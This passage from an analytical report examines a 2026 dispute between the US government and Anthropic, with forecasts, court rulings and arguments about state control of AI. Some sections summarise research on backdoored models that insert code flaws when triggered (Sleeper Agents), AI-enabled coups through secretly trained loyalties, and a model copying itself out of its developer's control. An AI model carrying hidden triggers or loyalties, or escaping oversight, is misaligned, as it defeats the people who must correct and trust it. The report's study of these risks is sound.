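| Securities filings | Lost contracts and departing executives | Four business days, or until the next quarterly report |
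| Letters from Congress | Questions that reveal an order's terms | About a week |
| Unpublished orders | Nothing directly | Months, years or for ever |

Court dockets gave the best evidence in Anthropic's case. The company sued five days after it received the designation letters, and the lawsuit later revealed Emil Michael's message that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But a developer that gives in without a lawsuit leaves no such record.

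Contract notices are useful for draft terms, such as the General Services Administration's proposed ban on refusals, because the agency asks for comments before it finalizes them. They are much less useful for military awards, because the Defense Department waits 90 days to publish much of its contract data and classified contracts may not appear at all.

Securities filings became a source of information about Anthropic in autumn 2026. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) notes that the company priced its shares on 18 November. A listed American company must normally report the end of a major contract or the departure of its chief executive within four business days. It has no general duty to report a government order that quickly, and it is not allowed to put classified information in a filing. The first hint of such an order may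 therefore be a sudden change in the wording of the company's risk factors.

Share prices react faster, but they measure a company's value rather than the conflict over control. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* found that traders' estimate of Anthropic's value at its share offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation, then recovered within a day or two. The recovery suggests that traders did not expect the designation to ruin the company. It is weak evidence about control, because a developer that accepts every government demand may be worth just as much.

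Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick six days after the June directive. Bills can also reveal what officials and legislators are considering. The Cairo Review found a reference to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and took it as a sign of contingency planning. Observers should save copies of what they find, because it may not stay public. The Commerce Department, for example, removed a page about its testing agreements with developers soon after publishing it.

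The public learned of the June directive on the first day only because Anthropic announced it. Because such orders are confidential, the absence of news about them should lower a probability estimate only slightly.

### What other forecasters expected

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, has a market that pays out if the government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a price of 37 per cent on 18 March 2026. Octagon AI (2026) recorded 40 per cent the following month, when only 419 contracts had traded in total. Each contract pays $1, so people had bet very little money. The quoted rule does not define "operational control".

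Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* is more precise, but hardly anyone has traded in it. It resolves yes only if the government directly manages the company or has the power to override its leaders on core decisions, and it excludes ordinary regulation.

The last column below converts each price into a yearly chance, on the assumption that the risk is constant.

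| Source | What the government must do | Price and date | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, in Octagon AI | Take "operational control" of any AI company or project before 2030 | 40%, April 2026 | 13% |
| Metaculus | "take control of any US AI company or project before 2029" | 20%, November 2025 | 7% |
| Manifold | "take control of Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030" | 23%, September 2025 | 6% |
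| Manifold | "functionally seize control of Anthropic" by the end of 2027 | 14%, April 2026 | 8% |

All four are well above the 1 to 3 per cent a year for state ownership, partly because they count control without ownership. Looser wording can push the number higher. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed 75 per cent for "soft nationalization" of any frontier company, though only three people had made forecasts. Prices are low for outright nationalization within a few months. The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reported in July 2026 that traders put the chance for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at roughly 4 per cent by January 2027, but it called such prices "just guesses".

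On compelled access, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 13 per cent chance in March 2026 to "Defense Production Act used to compel Anthropic" by July. On the same page, they gave a 12 per cent chance to Anthropic agreeing to "all lawful use". Traders on another Manifold page gave a 9 per cent chance to "The Pentagon invokes the Defense Production Act" at about the same time. Officials never carried out the threat to use the Act, and Anthropic kept its two limits.

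In June, FutureSearch (2026) estimated the chance that another leading developer would receive an order that "restricts, suspends, or bars access to one of its DEPLOYED models". It put the chance at 12 per cent by the end of 2026, 20 per cent by the middle of 2027 and 30 per cent by the end of 2027. It also estimated a chance of about 27 per cent that the government would make licences or pre-release checks compulsory for frontier models by the end of 2026. Neither had publicly happened by early December. A separate FutureSearch (2026) forecast put the chance of the federal government taking a stake of any size in Anthropic by January 2027 at 20 per cent. A stake would not necessarily give the government control, and under Kalshi's rules for such markets, even the announcement of a purchase can count.

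Longer forecasts are even less certain. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the research institute IAPS, reports workshop forecasts about a future advanced system it calls AIR-10. Assuming the system was first built in the United States, by 2035, participants put the chance that a government-led project would build it at 34 per cent on average. Forecasters averaged 28 per cent and subject experts 40 per cent. The average 90 per cent confidence range ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

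An observer can't simply include any of these figures in the calculation as another sign. Traders in March had already seen the ultimatum and the designation, so starting from a March price and multiplying by 3 for the ultimatum counts it twice. Prices from before 24 February are safe to use as a starting point.

### Scoring the result

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

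FutureSearch published its June forecast and later graded it, which few commentators do. It called its date for Fable 5's return close, having expected 9 July when the model came back on 1 July. Its probabilities did worse on the Brier score, where lower is better. It had given Americans only a 29 per cent chance of regaining access by 1 July, for a score of 0.50, and foreign customers about 5 per cent, for a score of 0.90. The betting markets did little better. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) shows that on 17 June Polymarket put the chance of the ban ending by 30 June at 29.5 per cent. The government lifted it on 30 June.

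The estimate in the worked forecast was 22 per cent on 25 September. An order had to be in force for 90 consecutive days before March 2027, so those days had to start by 1 December, and no known order of the required kind was in force that day. Only a hidden order could still make the answer yes, so the probability in early December is about 1 per cent.

If the answer is no, the September estimate will score 0.05, better than the 0.13 for the version that treated the designation as independent. That would be slight evidence for the discount. An observer who had stayed at 5 per cent all year would score better than both, but one outcome cannot show that ignoring the signs was wise. It takes dozens of scored forecasts to see whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five.

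Anyone still watching Anthropic needs a new question with a later deadline. The starting probability for that question should already include the events of 2026, so the observer should adjust it only for signs that appear after the new start date.

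## What such conflicts do to AI safety

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse or from behavior nobody intended. A fight over control can set this work back even if the government never wins, because it changes what developers dare to refuse, report and say in public. Government control itself may do good as well as harm. The disputes of 2026 gave fairly direct evidence about the effects of such fights, but claims about the effects of government control rest mostly on argument, since no government is known to have run a frontier developer.

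### The price of a usage limit

A developer may limit how its models are used for engineering reasons as well as moral ones. Anthropic's limits reflected its models' "edge cases, and failure modes", Amodei wrote in an email quoted in Judge Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026).

By keeping two limits, Anthropic risked far more than its Pentagon contract. It estimated that the full penalties would cost it between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Those clients could be affected too. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members had already built Claude-assisted work into what they sold the government, and might have to re-engineer it.

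The pressure continued after Lin blocked the widest ban. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling covers only Pentagon work, but a contractor that cannot tell which work its employees used Claude for may find it simplest to drop it everywhere. Anthropic had enough other business to absorb such losses, but a developer that earned half its income from defence contractors probably could not have kept resisting the pressure.

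Giving up a limit on how a model is used may reduce safety only modestly at first, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own limits. The greater harm may be that developers become less willing to set limits in the future. For example, a developer that discovers its model misidentifies vehicles in fog will hesitate to ask for a contract term restricting that use if the last company to insist on such a term was blacklisted.

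### Reporting a dangerous capability

In June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models a day after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Any developer that finds a similar fault in its own model now has to consider that it may lose the product if it reports the fault.

The incentive can be written as a comparison. Let q be the chance that a report leads to a ban and B the cost of the ban. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover the danger anyway and H the cost of having hidden it. Counting only money, a developer does better to report when

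q × B < p × H.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, finds that its new model gives useful help with a cyberattack. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders will find out and the concealment will cost it $1 billion, so silence has an expected cost of $200 million. A ban would cost $500 million. If one report in ten leads to a ban, reporting costs $50 million on average, and Larkfield should speak up. If half of reports lead to a ban, reporting the same danger costs $250 million on average, and silence is cheaper.

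Developers have behaved better since June than this arithmetic might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both went to the government first with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. That is only moderate evidence of candour about their own products, because the weaknesses were in other people's cryptography. California also requires developers to report serious incidents, which makes it riskier to hide one, but a worrying test result is not always an incident. Developers are most likely to keep quiet about doubtful findings, such as a jailbreak that works one time in fifty, and outside experts could often help to interpret those.

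### What the August ruling found about speech

To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that the penalties would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", that is, discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing. Lin found that they would, and the government did not dispute it. Her finding was about the likely effect of such penalties, and nobody counted how many people had kept quiet.

Lin relied partly on what others in the industry told her, including the 38 AI workers who supported Anthropic. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process". Lin also thought that officials had meant to make an example of Anthropic, because they announced the punishment online before starting the formal procedure. She presumed that they wanted to deter other AI companies and defence contractors.

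At the hearing, she asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer was reluctant to give a yes or no answer. An engineer at a rival company who doubts that its model is fit for choosing targets would have little assurance that raising the doubt wouldn't lose the company a government contract.

The D.C. Circuit saw less danger to speech. In April it described Anthropic's concerns as "primarily financial in nature", according to Index.vn's *Federal appeals court in Washington DC denies Anthropic request*. In September it rejected the free-speech claim. Many people supported Anthropic in that appeal, including 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. But the OpenAI and Google employees among them acted in their personal capacities, and no rival developer filed a brief in its own name. This is weak evidence that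 rival developers were afraid, because companies often prefer to speak through trade associations, several of which did file.

### Joint testing during the dispute

Anthropic's technical work with the government continued through both disputes. According to Lin's ruling, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before making it available externally, a few weeks after the blacklisting. It later gave government partners access and helped secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. Government testing of Fable 5 also continued after the June ban.

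Most of this comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to look cooperative. The government also badly wanted Mythos, and it might have been less patient with a developer whose models it did not need.

A more lasting problem is that, by Anthropic's account, good test results did not protect the company. If a developer can face a ban because of bad results and even after good ones, it has little reason to allow more testing than it must.

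### Safety training as a supply-chain risk

Alignment means making a model act on its makers' values and intentions. Developers do much of it through training, which includes teaching models to decline some requests. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, this ordinary practice could be grounds for excluding a supplier.

The D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's measures against misuse as "restrictions". Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a set of written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority then gave two verbs in the 2018 supply-chain law their broad dictionary meanings. As CCIA explains, it took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. The argument then runs as follows:

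1. A developer that trains a model skilfully arranges its design, and so manipulates it.
2. A model that declines a request denies the user a function.
3. The developer's motive is irrelevant.
4. A developer that trains its model to decline requests therefore fits the definition of a supply-chain risk.

This applies equally to a model that refuses to design a nerve agent and one that refuses to choose targets. Judge Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon thinks unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

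After the ruling, nearly every leading model seems to fit the law's definition, so officials can choose which developer to exclude. The law's other conditions still apply, so the ruling does not exclude every model with safety training. Anthropic's request for a rehearing could still change the ruling.

In a filing quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" train its own moral judgments into a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's contract term would not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

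A developer could respond by training a separate government model that refuses less, as Anthropic already does, which confines the change to one customer. It could also make the model everybody uses refuse less, or publish less about its training. The court drew on descriptions of Claude's training by Amodei and another Anthropic founder, Jared Kaplan. Publishing less would be particularly bad for safety because outside researchers need the same kind of information to check whether the training works.

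### The government's case for reliability

The government answers that people in danger must be able to rely on their tools. According to Lawfare, it worries that undisclosed guardrails, built to suit a company's private morality, could endanger troops and civilians. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The court's majority thought elected leaders and their appointees should weigh these dangers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

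Testing reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it. If 3,000 prompts that imitate real tasks produce no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, by a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of prompts). At that rate, an office making 20,000 requests a day would get about 20 refusals a day. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, and they may not in a war.

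Hidden behaviour is even harder to find, as Anthropic researchers have shown. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could plant such a trigger, though not that any developer has done so in a product.

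An army that wants reliable models needs them to have safety training. Models can depart from their makers' goals or repeat errors in their training data, and Lin noted that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Removing safety training might make a model refuse fewer requests but also make more errors. A buyer should therefore measure both refusals and errors, and ask for changes to particular refusals instead of treating all safety training as sabotage.

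### Why state control might make AI safer

Private companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help, according to a study by RAND, a research institute, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company then reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since. Theft of a model is dangerous because the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

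A state in charge of training could also stop a dangerous project earlier than a ban on release would. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model could do catastrophic harm before anyone releases it, for example if it copied itself out of the company's control or if a spy stole it during internal use.

The third argument is that companies racing each other may cut their tests short, and a single project would remove that pressure among its members. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites and gradually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by large technology companies or by one country. The plan depends on better models continuing to need enormous computing power, which governments can find and count. Belfield accepts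 that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or scattered data centres could achieve the same results.

A merger would not end the race between countries. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the main aim of an American project to be reaching human-level AI before the country's adversaries, and urges its leaders to keep the option of abandoning that aim. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argued that such a project might even make China race harder. On balance they opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

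### Why it might make AI more dangerous

Secrecy already weakens some checks on military AI. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. If the model started to misbehave on a classified network, Anthropic might learn of it only if an official chose to tell the company. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified branch that the public cannot "see, measure, or govern". The permanence is a guess, and the July tests of Kimi K3 suggest the paper was wrong that freely downloadable models had caught up with the leading ones. But the monitoring arrangement shows how such a split could begin.

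Military priorities could also displace caution. In Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, the section on responsible AI was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The title doesn't set safety policy, and the Pentagon does test its models, but the wording suggests that a researcher who asked for six more months of tests might meet resistance.

Competition provides checks that a single project would lose. Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5, and Anthropic used rival models as a benchmark for how serious it was. A merged project would have fewer outsiders able to find its faults and nothing comparable to test its claims against.

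The gravest danger is that a few people could use AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. Capable AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. A leader might replace people with systems loyal only to that leader, someone might secretly train widely used systems to be loyal to them, or a small group might keep the best models to itself. A single state AI project would make it easier for a small group to keep the best models, and a hidden loyalty trained into that project's models could spread through the whole government.

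The paper is a reasoned warning and describes no actual case. It assumes that AI will become able to replace large numbers of people in armies and ministries. It also considers coups by company executives, so private ownership alone is no protection. One remedy it proposes is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. That refusal could also count as manipulation on the D.C. Circuit's reading.

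Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes safeguards for a state project. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to approve a new training run. Staff who disagreed could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on one that American intelligence introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

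These proposals draw on expert interviews and government precedents. They describe a careful project but don't show that a government would set one up. The Pentagon's record gives some reason to doubt that it would, since Hegseth skipped steps that Congress required in the supply-chain law.

### Gains and losses at each level

| Level of control | What safety may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
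| 0: customer or regulator | Outside tests, security standards, incident reports | Little, if the rules are sound |
| 1: permitted uses | Limits that voters can change | Limits based on the developer's knowledge of its model |
| 2: access and release | Power to stop a dangerous release | Defenders' access to the model, willingness to report faults |
| 3: training, computing power or staff | Power to slow development before release | The developer's say over safety training, staff who disagree |
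| 4: ownership or operation | Unified security, power to halt all the firm's work | Independent refusal, outside scrutiny |

The losses at level 2 affect security as well as business. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organizations that defend critical software, and a longer ban would have given attackers time to catch up.

Governments can get many of the gains at the lower levels of the scale. Belfield describes rules that would require companies to give notice of large training runs, protect their weights, open their data centres to auditors and submit to independent tests. Intelligence agencies could advise on security without owning anything. Levels 3 and 4 mainly add the power to slow or stop work inside the company, and bring the greatest risks of secrecy and concentrated power. Whether that added power is worth the risks depends largely on how likely companies are to continue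 dangerous training after a regulator has warned them.

### What to do when signs appear

Developers and officials should agree on terms while relations are still good. Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, could have listed the exceptions to the company's limits in the contract, so that officers would not have to call and ask for them. A contract can also list the requests a model will decline, require notice when a new version changes that list, and set a period for moving to another supplier. Hegseth's January memorandum was a good opportunity to raise these points, but by the time of the three-day ultimatum it was too late. Prior agreement would reduce honest misunderstandings, though it would not stop an official who wanted a public fight.

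Governments should separate the people who test AI models from those who buy them. Emil Michael both negotiated with Anthropic and assessed its risk, so nobody could be sure which job had shaped his judgement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar problem, because it answers to the commerce secretary, who can ban the models it tests.

American aviation offers a useful model. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration usually doesn't penalize pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. In a similar program for AI, officials could promise not to punish developers for reporting faults, while remaining free to restrict dangerous models. In Larkfield's case, this would lower q for minor faults and make honesty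 less risky.

Officials who restrict a model should give the developer the full technical finding and publish a summary without the dangerous details. The summary should cover what the model can do, whether comparable models can do it too, and what would end the restriction. The Pentagon could have avoided part of its dispute with Anthropic by asking the company about Claude. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled."

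Outside evaluators can prepare for these conflicts by running the same tests on every version of a model and keeping the results. If a developer signs a government contract in March and its public model stops declining certain requests in April, evaluators can compare the new results with the earlier ones. They can't test classified versions this way, so developers and agencies would have to agree beforehand on who may test those. Because evaluators' results are most useful when both the developer and the government dislike them, evaluators also need funding that neither can withdraw.
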